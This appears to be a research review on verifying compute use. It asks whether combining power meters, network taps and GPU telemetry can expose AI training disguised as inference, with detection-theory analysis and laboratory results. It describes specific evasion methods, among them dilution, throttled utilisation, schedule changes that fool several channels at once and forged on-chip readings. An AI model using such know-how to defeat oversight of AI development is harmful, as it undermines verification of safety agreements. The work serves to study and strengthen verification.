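# Whether combining power, network and on-chip signals makes AI training harder to disguise

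## The three signals and the ways to combine them

Compute verification means checking, from outside an organisation, what its AI chips are doing. It grew out of proposals for rules and international agreements that would limit the training of large AI models. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests, and some of these proposals would not restrict it. Both run on the same chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in the same buildings. A verifier who has counted every chip in a data centre therefore still has to find out whether the chips are training models or running inference, and the operator may have reason to lie about it.

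Verifiers can use the power chips consume, the data they send one another and the readings they report about themselves. Each has weaknesses that a determined operator can exploit. Much of the writing on the subject is somewhat hopeful about combining them, on the reasoning that an operator who must fool a power meter, a network tap and the chip's own counters at the same time will make a mistake.

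*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method for data centres whose location the verifier already knows. The operator keeps a register of what each chip did, the verifier checks it, and the operator then has to show that the chip-hours still unexplained are too few for a forbidden training run. This method shows most clearly why the verifier needs to tell training from inference, because any hour of genuine inference that it cannot distinguish from training counts as unexplained.

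In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguish two kinds of evader, the person trying to cheat this check. A cloud tenant rents GPU time and controls only their own programs, while a hardware operator owns the machines and controls all the software on them. The tenant matters because splitting a training run across several cloud providers can keep each part below a reporting threshold. The providers can piece the run together only if each can recognise training on its own GPUs.

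### What training and inference do to the hardware

A training run repeats one cycle, called the training step. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model. In the backward pass, they work out how each weight should change, and these corrections are called gradients. The chips then exchange gradients so that they all apply the same correction, and the optimizer update changes the weights. An inference request needs no backward pass, gradient exchange or update. Its prefill phase is essentially a forward pass over the whole prompt, and its decode phase produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

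A chip's power draw closely follows the training step. It is high during the forward and backward passes, when the chip is busy, and falls during the gradient exchange, when the chip mostly waits. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use published measurements in which the cycle repeats about once a second, the busy phase takes up 55 to 80 per cent of it, and the draw is about 30 per cent lower during the exchange. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, so in a large run the draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together. The rate at which steps repeat is the run's cadence.

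The optimizer update shows up on a finer scale. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the supply current of a single NVIDIA H200 GPU and found that the update produces a short quiet period with its own frequency content, probably because memory bandwidth limits its speed. A lone GPU exchanges no gradients with others, so the slow cycle almost vanishes. On a single A100, an older NVIDIA chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured a swing of about 0.4 per cent of board power. Near the chip, the easiest part of the training step to detect is therefore mainly the optimizer update, while at the building's supply it is the pause for gradient exchange.

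Gradient exchange is also the event to look for on the network. Scher and Thiergart think an especially promising approach is to cap the bandwidth between a group of chips (128 in their example) and the outside at a level that lets inference tokens through but is too low for gradients. However, the gap between the two kinds of traffic may shrink. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that decentralised training, which needs less bandwidth between groups of chips, is improving. They also list heavy traffic between chips as a sign of both distributed training and distributed inference, since GPUs that share a model too large for one of them must exchange data even to answer a question.

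The chip's own counters record training steps as repeating patterns in utilisation, memory use and power. They also show memory use rising early in a run and then staying level. Rahman and Tajdari emphasise energy. A backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so training on a token uses about three times as much energy as reading it, and in their view no evader can get round that. But the ratio applies per token, and none of the instruments discussed here counts tokens. An operator cannot reduce the energy each training token needs but can train on fewer tokens per hour, which lowers average power and slows the run.

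Inference usually has no comparable rhythm. Prefill is brief and heavy on arithmetic, while decode draws less power because memory traffic limits its speed. A busy server handles many requests at once and adds or drops some at every step, so the pattern keeps changing. Kimpson and colleagues model the result as broadband noise, but they have not checked this model against measured traces. Training is also steadier over longer periods. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) likens it to a firm industrial load that holds thousands of chips at or near rated power for days or months, whereas inference rises and falls with demand.

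Some other workloads resemble training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 GPU and compared their arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations per byte fetched from memory, with that of training. Of these, 101 fell inside the training range, and some prefill matched training almost exactly. A steady rhythm doesn't prove that a server is training either. Kimpson and colleagues point out that servers that only do prefill, and bulk jobs such as large evaluations, also repeat synchronised passes and may show a cycle much like that of training.

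### Where each reading comes from

A channel is one source of measurements about a chip or a cluster. The table compares the four relevant channels. Two of them, the current probe and the facility meter, measure power.

| Channel | Where it sits | Usual speed | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip telemetry (NVML) | Inside the GPU, behind a software interface | About 1 reading a second in detection tests | Activity elsewhere in the machine; cycles as fast as the usual cadence | Whoever controls the software that reads it |
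| Current probe | Around one GPU's power cables | Up to 10 million readings a second | Steady draw; every other GPU | Someone with physical access to the probe |
| Facility meter | On the supply of a rack, row or building | About 10 readings a second | Which chip or job causes a change | Nobody, if the verifier's seals hold; the operator can still reshape the load behind it |
| Network tap | On links between chips | Continuous, as data pass | Work inside a single chip; links without a tap | Depends on who builds and guards the tap |

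NVML, NVIDIA's management library, is the least burdensome of the four to use. Rahman and Tajdari used it to record GPU and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the connection between a GPU and its host computer. Polling these nine readings once a second does not measurably slow the workload, whereas a more detailed profiling method adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time. Tracing a cycle takes more than two readings per cycle, so once-a-second telemetry cannot trace a one-second cadence and has to rely on slower patterns and on how the readings move together. The nine readings also exclude NVLink, the fast link between GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier learned to recognise gradient traffic over NVLink, but it can only have picked up the effects of that traffic on other readings.

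How far these counters can be trusted depends on who is trying to evade detection. A cloud provider reads them from a layer that the tenant does not control. A hardware operator controls that layer too, and could invent the values or replay a recording of permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp regard this as the main weakness of on-chip telemetry. O'Gara and colleagues report that users can already reset the related performance counters on today's chips. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge the problem and make their results conditional on a tamper-resistant path for reading the counters, cryptographic signatures on the data and a secure start-up for the monitoring software.

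With a current probe, the operator no longer controls the reading. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the H200's cables and sampled at about 10 MHz. It responded only to changes faster than 34 cycles a second, so it did not register steady draw and picked up a one-second cadence only indirectly, as a change in the strength of faster fluctuations. The megahertz rate was more than they needed, since almost all the useful signal lay below about 20 kHz. Access is the larger difficulty, because someone has to fit a probe to each monitored GPU, protect it from tampering and probably keep a permanent watch on site. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded the power of H100s every tenth of a second, which is slower than the probe but faster than NVML, and fast enough to follow the cadence of a large run.

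A facility meter covers far more chips with far less effort. It also detects larger training runs more easily, because the power swings of N chips stepping in time add up to N times the swing of one, while the fluctuations of N unrelated servers grow only with the square root of N. A meter that averages over a full second cancels out a one-second cycle, and in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the meter needed to take at least two readings a second. In their scheme, the verifier owns the meter and chooses its specification, while the operator controls everything behind it, including any batteries that might smooth the load. The meter detects a periodic load, which may not come from training.

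Sources differ on whether a network tap requires trust in the operator's hardware. Kimpson and colleagues group it with the channels that do, and prefer power for that reason. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count it among devices that are separate from the chips, "mutually vetted" by the parties and possible to retrofit to existing hardware. Both can be right, because an operator has more control over its own switch, which reports its own traffic, than over a sealed device built in a jointly supervised workshop. No suitable tap has been through that process yet, and Baker and colleagues list its design and manufacture among the open problems. Besides measuring volume and timing, their tap would capture the data themselves and check them against the workload that the operator declared, which is a stronger test but a greater threat to trade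 secrets. Encryption between chips, which O'Gara and colleagues discuss as a way to protect model weights and limit the size of clusters, would hide the data from a tap without the keys. The same report describes how data could travel between GPUs through the host computer, a slower route that a tap on only the fast links would miss.

### Ways of combining them

Fusion means turning several channels into one decision. The most direct form is pooling, in which a single classifier receives all the measurements. Rahman and Tajdari do this on a small scale within one channel, deriving 166 features from nine readings. Some of these features, such as the ratio of power to utilisation, combine two readings, and a classifier that pooled power, traffic and telemetry could find similar relations between channels. It would need training examples in which every channel recorded the same workload at the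 same time, and what it learned might not carry over to a disguise absent from those examples.

Verdict fusion classifies a workload separately on each channel, then combines the results by a rule. Flagging the workload when any channel indicates training catches more training but raises more false alarms than requiring all channels to agree. Gargiulo and Kulp use a small version of the "any" rule. When their classifier labels a recording as inference, a second test checks for the dip that an optimizer update leaves and can overturn the label. They set the test's threshold so that it overturned none of the genuine inference in their collection. Because both tests use the same current trace, the example shows how a combining rule behaves but provides little evidence about combining different channels.

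An agreement check tests whether the readings from two channels are consistent. For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the power the GPU reported with the power a smart plug measured at the wall. In the ordinary workloads, the wall reading was 0.97 watts for each watt the GPU reported, plus a fixed 76 watts for the rest of the machine. An operator who under-reported power through NVML would break that relation, and the verifier could detect this without any examples of training. Baker and colleagues propose a similar check for data centres, in which a trusted set of chips reruns samples of the declared work and the verifier checks that the total declared work matches the amount of computing inferred from power meters.

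Checking whether the signals agree is better at catching false readings than disguised workloads. If the operator changes what the chips do so that training resembles serving, the meter and the counters will both measure the altered activity correctly, so they will agree. The desktop data include a partial exception, in which some disguises made the CPU work hard and the extra power appeared at the wall but not in the GPU's own reading.

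### Two senses of independence

Proposals to combine channels usually call them independent, which can mean two things. Channels are statistically independent if a disguised run that escapes the power meter is no more likely than any other disguised run to escape the network tap. They are institutionally independent if different parties control them, so that corrupting one party gives no control over the other channels.

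Whether two channels measure different things does not determine whether an operator can forge both. NVML's power reading and a clamp on the same GPU's cables measure nearly the same quantity, and a workload with an innocent power profile would probably pass both. The operator can forge only the NVML reading, however. NVML's power and PCIe readings measure quite different things, but a forger who controls the interface can falsify both.

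Power and network traffic look like a better pair, because a verifier could own both instruments and they measure different physical quantities. But both signals depend on the training schedule. The exchange of gradients causes both the dip at the building's power meter and the burst on the network, so an operator who changes when the exchange happens, or how much work precedes it, changes both traces. Dilution, which mixes training with a larger amount of permitted work, should weaken the evidence in the counters, the current and the traffic together. A single change that weakens every channel is a common-cause evasion, and it works even if the verifier controls every instrument and none has been tampered with.

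The shared schedule may also help the verifier. Since the power dip and the network burst should occur together, regular network exchanges alongside an unusually flat power trace would be a reason to investigate. How often a disguise produces this mismatch would have to be measured.

### The layered proposals and the doubt about them

Baker and colleagues make the fullest case for combining signals. They describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features on the chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would reinforce one another. They also say that the three technical layers can probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. Their claim of independence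 is most plausible between the technical layers and the human ones, since changing the training schedule doesn't affect what an engineer tells an inspector. It is less certain among the three technical layers, because their signals all depend on the same training schedule.

O'Gara and colleagues argue for defence in depth against physical tampering with chips, using several protective features so that an attacker is less likely to get past all of them, and anti-tamper mechanisms that cross-check and trigger one another. They also suggest metering several quantities at once, because redundant readings make tampering harder. Rahman and Tajdari cite their report and apply the idea to disguised workloads. They write that monitoring at the device, cluster and facility levels forces an adversary to evade all layers at once, and that the burden of evasion is "cumulative across layers". Their results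 for NVML alone would then be a minimum for what a layered monitor can achieve.

They did not test the remark about cost, which depends on an assumption. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the minimum costs of fooling each of three channels separately. Fooling all three costs at least the largest of these, because the disguise has to work on that channel too. It costs the sum only if each channel needs its own disguise and the disguises neither help nor hinder one another. If one change to the schedule fools all three, the cost may stay near the largest of the three. If hiding from one instrument makes the run stand out on another, the cost could exceed the sum, or there might be no working disguise at any price an operator would pay.

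Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are more confident. In *How to Catch a GPU*, they expect that inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms and reruns of declared work would together be enough to prevent violations inside monitored facilities. Their confidence rests partly on a last resort that doesn't depend on the signals, in which the verifier has the hardware switched off if doubt remains. Scher and Thiergart were more doubtful about the signals themselves. They judged that classifying work from outside measures such as power would likely be difficult against a state, though more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to code.

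The deeper doubt comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to fool classifiers. Attackers in that field have repeatedly beaten several weak defences at once by treating them as a single target. An adaptive evader, who chooses a disguise with the detector in mind, can do the same here. In one round of experiments, Rahman and Tajdari gave the evader a copy of the detector to consult while the workload ran, and the evader trained only when the copy did not flag the workload. Such a copy could cover more than one channel, since an operator who owns the building can buy a power meter and a network tap as good as the verifier's and test disguises against both.

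The comparison with machine learning also has limits. Someone attacking an image classifier can often alter the image while giving up almost nothing, whereas an operator who reshapes a training run loses throughput or learning efficiency, as Kimpson and colleagues stress. The chips must also still exchange gradients. Combined monitoring might therefore succeed by making evasion too inefficient to be worthwhile, even if evasion remained possible, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

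A search found no published study that combined power, network and on-chip measurements and tested the result against an adaptive evader, though a single search cannot show that none exists. The nearest work uses one channel or close to one. Rahman and Tajdari used the smart plug to validate NVML's power reading, not as an input to their classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp mention sensor fusion as a possible use for their probe but do not pursue it. Kimpson and colleagues give their simulated verifier one series of power readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) appears from its title to be a study of the current. None of the first three studies used a network tap.

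## What detection theory says about combining signals

Detection theory sets limits on what a verifier can gain from combining channels, even without experiments that combine them. It treats the verifier's problem as a hypothesis test, a choice between two explanations of the same readings. Kimpson and colleagues set up their power-meter study this way. Under the first hypothesis, the facility runs the workload it declared, and under the second, it has replaced inference with a training run. Let P be the probability distribution of readings that permitted work produces in one observation window, and Q the distribution under disguised training. The study's simulations use five-minute windows.

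The verifier can flag permitted work, which is a false alarm, or fail to detect training, which is a miss. It normally sets the false-alarm rate first, because each false alarm means accusing an honest operator, and then tries to miss as little training as possible.

### How fast evidence accumulates

Suppose a power meter shows a steady beat in 10 per cent of windows when a facility does permitted work and in 50 per cent when it trains. A window with a beat is then five times as likely under training as under permitted work, and a window without one is 0.56 times as likely. These numbers are likelihood ratios. If the windows are independent, the verifier multiplies their ratios and raises the alarm when the product passes a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate misses less training. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi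 and colleagues, 2025) takes this lemma as a starting point.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so that each window adds a certain amount of evidence. Relative entropy, written D(P‖Q), is the average of that amount over the readings x that permitted work produces:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D is zero when permitted work and training produce the same readings equally often, and it grows as they diverge. For the meter above, D is about 0.37 per window. According to the Chernoff–Stein lemma, if the verifier keeps the false-alarm rate below a fixed level, the best achievable miss rate over n independent windows shrinks roughly as exp(−nD). D is averaged over readings from permitted work because a miss occurs when training produces a record that looks like permitted work.

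Swapping the two distributions gives D(Q‖P), which is 0.51 for the same meter. It measures how fast the evidence grows while training is under way, and how fast false alarms shrink if the verifier fixes the miss rate instead. A verifier that must decide after a set number of windows has to trade one rate against the other. A verifier with a permanently installed meter can instead decide once it has seen enough evidence. Modak and colleagues prove that a verifier with this freedom can achieve both rates at once, even if an adversary watches the past readings and adapts to them.

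### What an extra channel adds

Let X be the power reading from a window and Y the network reading from the same window. Relative entropy obeys a chain rule:

D(X and Y) = D(X) + D(Y given X)

The last term is the evidence that the network reading adds once the verifier knows the power reading. Like every relative entropy, it cannot be negative, so the two channels together carry at least as much evidence as power alone. With short records, too, the best detector using both channels does at least as well as the best single-channel detector at any false-alarm rate, because it can ignore one of the channels.

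How much a second channel adds depends on how it is related to the first. It adds nothing if it only repeats the first, as an accurate second meter on the same cable would. If the channels are independent during both permitted work and training, their evidence adds up. Most real pairs probably lie in between, since a burst of user requests raises a server's power and its traffic together. If two readings follow bell curves, training shifts both by the same amount, and their fluctuations have correlation r, the pair provides 2/(1 + r) times as much evidence as one channel. With r at 0.8, the second channel adds only about 11 per cent.

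Two channels together can provide more evidence than the sum of what each provides alone. Suppose that in permitted work two channels move together in 90 per cent of windows, and that a disguise leaves each channel looking normal on its own but breaks the link, so that they agree only half the time. Neither channel alone provides any evidence, however long the verifier watches, but together they provide 0.37 per window, as much as the meter in the first example. This is the theoretical case for agreement checks. Verdict fusion can lose this evidence, because a verifier that judges each channel separately and keeps only the verdicts discards how the readings moved together. No processing of the readings can raise their relative entropy, and reducing them to yes or no usually lowers it.

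### Counting alarms

Verdict fusion is still easier to run than a pooled detector. For example, three channels might each catch 50 per cent of disguised runs and flag 1 per cent of permitted ones. If the verifier raises the alarm when any channel does, and the channels err independently, all three miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent of disguised runs, so the rule catches 87.5 per cent. If the channels always miss the same runs, the rule catches 50 per cent, the same as one channel alone. The table gives the same calculation for two stricter rules, with the lowest and highest values that any pattern of dependence could produce.

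| Alarm rule | Training caught, if independent | Possible range | False alarms, if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any channel | 87.5% | 50–100% | 2.97% | 1–3% |
| At least two of three | 50% | 25–75% | 0.03% | 0–1.5% |
| All three | 12.5% | 0–50% | 0.0001% | 0–1% |

The general limits hold for both detections and false alarms, however the channels depend on one another. The "any" rule fires at least as often as the most active channel, and at most as often as the sum of the channels' rates, capped at 100 per cent. The "all" rule fires at most as often as the least active channel. With k channels, its rate is at least the sum of their rates minus k − 1, or zero if that is negative.

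The jump from 50 to 87.5 per cent overstates the benefit of the "any" rule, because false alarms almost triple at the same time. To bring them back to 1 per cent, the verifier must tighten each channel to flag only about 0.33 per cent of permitted work. If each channel's score follows a bell curve, a channel that caught half of the disguised runs at the old threshold now catches about 35 per cent, and the three together catch 72.5 per cent. A verifier that adds the three scores and applies one threshold to the total catches about 96 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, because three readings that each fall just short of an alarm can together exceed the threshold for the total.

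False alarms also accumulate over time. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per window means about three false alarms a day from one channel and nearly nine from three channels under the "any" rule. Before accusing anyone, a verifier would need to combine the windows and judge the whole run, as Kimpson and colleagues do with a day of simulated readings.

The 87.5 per cent figure also depends on independence. How often the channels miss together depends on the disguise, and the evader chooses that.

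### When the evader chooses the disguise

Write Dᵢ(s) for the evidence per window that channel i provides against disguise s. If the channels are independent once the disguise is fixed, their joint evidence is the sum of these terms, and a well-informed evader picks the disguise with the smallest sum. Under any disguise, each channel provides at least as much evidence as it does under the disguise that suits it worst. It follows that:

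min over s of Σ Dᵢ(s) ≥ Σ min over s of Dᵢ(s)

Combined channels guarantee at least as much evidence as the sum of what each would guarantee alone. The two amounts are equal only when one disguise is the best choice against every channel. Otherwise, the best disguises against different channels conflict, and this conflict makes the combined guarantee larger than the sum.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. The verifier has a power meter and a network tap, and the evader starts with three disguises. Disguise A nearly flattens the power trace but leaves the network traffic conspicuous. Disguise B does the reverse, and disguise C hides both moderately well. The last row adds a fourth disguise, which the evader discovers later. The miss rates are exp(−nD) with n = 20 windows.

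| Disguise | D, power | D, network | D, both | Miss rate, power alone | Miss rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 | 14% | practically zero |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | practically zero | practically zero |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.005% | 2 in a billion |
| Common-cause | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 5% | 0.25% |

If the verifier has only the power meter, the evader picks A, which gives the verifier 0.1 units of evidence per window. If the verifier has only the network tap, the evader picks B, which also gives 0.1. If the verifier has both, A and B give the most evidence, so the evader picks C, which gives 1.0. The two separate minimums add up to 0.2, and the other 0.8 arises because no single option minimizes the evidence from both signals.

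The fourth disguise is less effective than A against the power meter and less effective than B against the tap, so anyone testing one channel at a time would rank it second. Against both channels together it is the best available, and it cuts the guaranteed evidence from 1.0 to 0.3. To bring the miss rate down to 1 per cent, the verifier needs 5 windows (25 minutes) against C and 16 windows (80 minutes) against the fourth disguise. A verifier with only the power meter would need 47 windows, or almost four hours, against A. Fusion therefore still helps, but mostly by adding up weak evidence, and little of the gain comes from the difficulty of hiding from both channels at once.

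A common-cause evasion like this one helps the evader if it leaves less joint evidence than the best combination of disguises that each target one channel, even if it is not the best disguise against any one of them.

Relative entropy measures how quickly the evidence shrinks when an evader dilutes training with permitted work. The meter described earlier shows a beat in 10 per cent of permitted windows and 50 per cent of training windows. If only a tenth of the windows, picked at random, contain training, the beat appears in 14 per cent of them, and the evidence per window falls about fifty-fold, from 0.37 to 0.007. At small shares the evidence falls roughly with the square of the share, so halving the share again leaves only about a quarter of it. This holds for the joint readings of any number of channels, since the mixing happens in the workload and affects every instrument. The verifier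 recovers some of the lost evidence because the evader must run for longer to finish the same amount of training. At a tenth of the speed the run lasts ten times as long, and the verifier ends up with about a fifth of the total evidence that undiluted training would have given.

The diluted LoRA that Gargiulo and Kulp tested works in a similar way. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by updating only a small set of added weights. Their evader interleaved these small updates with inference, so one of the fingerprints of training appeared in a window that was mostly inference. The disguise slowed training. It should also weaken network evidence, because a run that updates fewer weights has fewer gradients to exchange, but they tested it on a single GPU, which has no other GPU to exchange gradients with.

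A disguise that leaves almost no evidence is no threat if it also prevents almost all training, so the minimum should be taken only over disguises that leave the evader a useful amount of training. In the toy example, the verifier's position depends heavily on whether the fourth disguise slows the run by 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

### Evaders who switch disguises

The toy example assumes that the evader picks one disguise and keeps it for the whole run. Brandão, Harrow and colleagues (2013), in *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements*, study a stronger opponent, who picks a new disguise for each observation after seeing all the earlier ones. They find that adapting gives no long-run advantage. The best achievable rate is still exp(−nD), where D is now the smallest relative entropy between any permitted source and any disguised one.

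Their result requires the set of disguises to include every random blend of its members. In their example, one coin lands heads a third of the time and another two thirds of the time, and each is easy to tell from a fair coin after enough tosses. But an adversary who blends the two by picking one at random before each toss produces a record that no test can tell from a fair coin's.

To extend the coin example to two channels, let permitted work be two independent fair coins, one for power and one for network. One disguise makes the power coin land heads a third of the time and the network coin two thirds, and the other disguise swaps them. Either one provides about 0.118 of evidence per window. If an evader switches between them at random, each channel looks fair on its own. A verifier with both records can still notice that the coins agree slightly less often than they should, but this provides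 only about 0.006 per window, a twentieth of the original figure. The second channel still helps, as the chain rule requires, though only slightly. Measuring how well a detector catches each disguise separately therefore does not show how well it would catch a mixture of them.

The operator can also influence what permitted work looks like. Permitted work varies, and the minimum in the theorem by Brandão and colleagues is taken over permitted sources as well as disguised ones. An operator who routinely runs permitted jobs with a steady repeating cycle brings P closer to Q without training anything. If some permitted job looks the same as some disguise in every channel, the minimum is zero, and neither more instruments nor longer observation will separate them. The verifier would then need something else, such as a narrower list of permitted jobs or a rerun of the declared work.

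### How far to trust the miss rates

The exp(−nD) formula is an asymptotic approximation of how fast the probability of a miss falls as the number of windows grows, and it omits factors that matter when there are few windows. *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (2015) states the lemma as an asymptotic result and treats it as a corollary of finer expansions.

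In the first example, with D at 0.37 and 20 windows, the formula gives a miss rate of 0.06 per cent. The exact rate is easy to calculate because the verifier only has to count windows with a beat. If it flags runs with six or more such windows, it flags 1.1 per cent of permitted runs and misses 2.1 per cent of training runs, more than thirty times the formula's figure. The miss rates in the toy example rank the disguises correctly, but figures such as "2 in a billion" are not reliable forecasts for the same reason.

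The formula also assumes that the windows are independent, but successive windows of one training run usually are not. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a run keeps the same typical cadence and background jobs all day, so a run that is hard to detect at noon tends to be hard to detect at one o'clock. *The Generalized Chernoff-Stein Lemma, Applications and Examples (2025)* extends the lemma to correlated observations by using the relative entropy of the whole record, which can be much less than n times the value for one window. Waiting longer may therefore help less than the toy example suggests. For some of the runs Kimpson and colleagues simulated, their test's evidence did not grow at all over time.

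### Why a trained classifier can fall short

The results so far apply to the best possible detector, which knows the exact probabilities P and Q. A real verifier has recordings of some permitted jobs and some disguises, and a classifier trained on them. The guarantee that an extra channel never hurts does not hold for this classifier, because it has to learn more features, and more relations between them, from the same number of runs. It even has to learn to ignore a channel that carries no useful information. With more channels, it can also pick up patterns that appear only under the lab conditions in which the runs were recorded.

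The training data mainly lacks variety in disguises. A classifier trained on a thousand recordings of one disguise can learn in great detail how that disguise behaves, but may learn very little about the next. When Rahman and Tajdari left whole disguises out of the training data, most families of disguise stayed easy to catch, but the best classifier caught fewer than 90 per cent of runs in five of the twenty families. An evader will look for families like those five. In the toy example, a classifier trained only on A and B could reach near-perfect accuracy by looking for one flat channel and one conspicuous one, without learning anything that would help it detect the common-cause disguise.

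Detection theory offers some guidance about which examples to collect. In the setting that Brandão and colleagues analyse, the best test is the likelihood-ratio test for the permitted source and the disguise that are hardest to tell apart. They prove that this test does at least as well, in the long run, against every other disguise in the set. Ordinary detector training instead minimises the average error over whatever mixture of disguises the laboratory happened to record. One good attempt at finding the hardest disguise helps a verifier more than additional recordings of easy ones.

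The rule for combining scores is another source of weakness. When channels are independent, their log-likelihood ratios add, so a detector that sums these scores is optimal as long as every score is correct. Suppose a run scores +3 on power, +3 on network traffic and −8 on the chip's own counters, with positive numbers pointing to training. The sum is −2, or odds of about seven to one in favour of permitted work, even though two of the three channels indicate training.

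That result would be right if nobody could falsify the counters. But a hardware operator who can replay readings from permitted work can produce a reassuring score while training in secret. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an operator who trains in secret also forges the counters this way. Any reading is then at least 5 per cent as likely under training as under permitted work, so the counters' score cannot fall below ln 0.05, or about −3. With the score at that limit, the sum becomes +3, and the odds are about twenty to one in favour of training. Limiting how far each channel can lower the sum loses little accuracy when the readings are genuine. A classifier trained only on genuine readings has no examples of forgery from which to learn such a limit.

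## Laboratory tests of disguised training on real GPUs

In three studies from 2026, researchers trained models on real GPUs, disguised the training as other work and counted how often a detector caught it. Rahman and Tajdari's detector used the chip's own counters. Gargiulo and Kulp's used readings from a current probe, as did Tom Kimpson's in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, which is separate from the facility-meter simulations by Kimpson and colleagues. Each detector used only one instrument, so a combined detection rate has to be calculated.

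### Nine counters on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours, on nine NVIDIA models ranging from a laptop card to the B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 were other activity such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and idling. Rahman and Tajdari cut the NVML records into overlapping 30-second windows and trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, to label each window as training or not.

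The forest labelled 98.2 per cent of the windows correctly. It identified 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others as training. Rahman and Tajdari trained the forest on four fifths of the runs and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every run had been used as a test. In each rotation, no run appeared in both sets, but different runs of the same disguise did. The 98.2 per cent therefore mostly measures accuracy on disguises the forest had already been trained on. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly quote it as the average for unseen disguises.

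The false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent is high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 separate 30-second windows, so a GPU doing only permitted work would produce about 88 false flags a day. Rahman and Tajdari also report 100 per cent accuracy on new runs of undisguised work, provided the training data covered all nine GPU models. All the permitted work in their collection was undisguised, so the two figures cannot describe the same detector. Rahman and Tajdari do not explain the difference. One possibility is that the examples of disguised training, which resemble permitted work by design, made the forest more likely to flag real permitted work.

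When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the training data, the forest's accuracy on that model stayed above 99 per cent. A forest trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, so a verifier would need to train on recordings from a range of hardware.

This detector pools nine signals, but few of its features combine different counters. Of the 166 features, 117 describe a single counter, for example its average or spread, and 15 more compare a counter with its own earlier values. The few that combine counters include total PCIe traffic in both directions and utilisation relative to clock speed. Partway through the experiments, Rahman and Tajdari added the correlation between power and memory use, which helped detect training disguised as inference.

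The trees can also combine features on their own. Logistic regression, which adds up features with fixed weights, reached only 89.8 per cent on the same data, so a good part of the forest's accuracy depends on how features occur together. However, some of these combinations may involve two features of the same counter. Rahman and Tajdari do not report how the forest performs when any one of the nine signals is removed, so their results do not show how much pooling the signals contributed.

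### Five rounds against the counters

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised disguises that targeted the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on recordings of those disguises. They ended up with 20 families of disguise, which the table groups by what they change. The third column gives detection by a classifier trained only on undisguised work. The last column gives the result of a held-out-strategy test, in which the classifier was trained on other disguises but not on the family under test.

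| What the disguise changes | Families | Caught by a classifier with no examples of disguise | Caught in the held-out-strategy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard or how steadily the GPU works | 6 | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| How much memory the run uses | 1 | 18% | 98% |
| Resemblance to other workloads, such as mining | 2 | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Resemblance to inference, including dilution | 3 | 52–100% | 87–100% |
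| Several features at once, or added idle time | 2 | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| How the work is spread over several GPUs | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Dilution designed by a white-box evader | 2 | not measured | 43–87% |

In the held-out-strategy test, the classifier's average detection rate was 95.2 per cent across the 18 families that did not use knowledge of the detector, and 92.2 per cent across all 20. These averages weight every family equally, and five families had much lower rates than the rest. The most effective evasion without knowledge of the detector was training that kept the GPU's utilisation low, which the classifier caught 59.1 per cent of the time. It caught a feedback controller that regulated utilisation 80.4 per cent of the time, and diluted training 87.3 per cent. The rate was similar, at 87.4 per cent, for a white-box evader who diluted full fine-tuning, in which every weight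 changes. The classifier did worst against a white-box evader who diluted LoRA updates, catching this only 42.6 per cent of the time.

Even the held-out rates may overstate the detector's performance, because its training data included other disguises from the same round, often similar to the one being tested. The previous round's classifier, which had not trained on any of the new disguises, caught 20 to 95 per cent of the second round's disguises, depending on the family, and 48 to 57 per cent of the third round's. In the white-box round, its lowest rate was 6 per cent. A real verifier would be in much the same position when an evader first used a new disguise. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had seen, but a real verifier can retrain only if it has recordings of the disguise.

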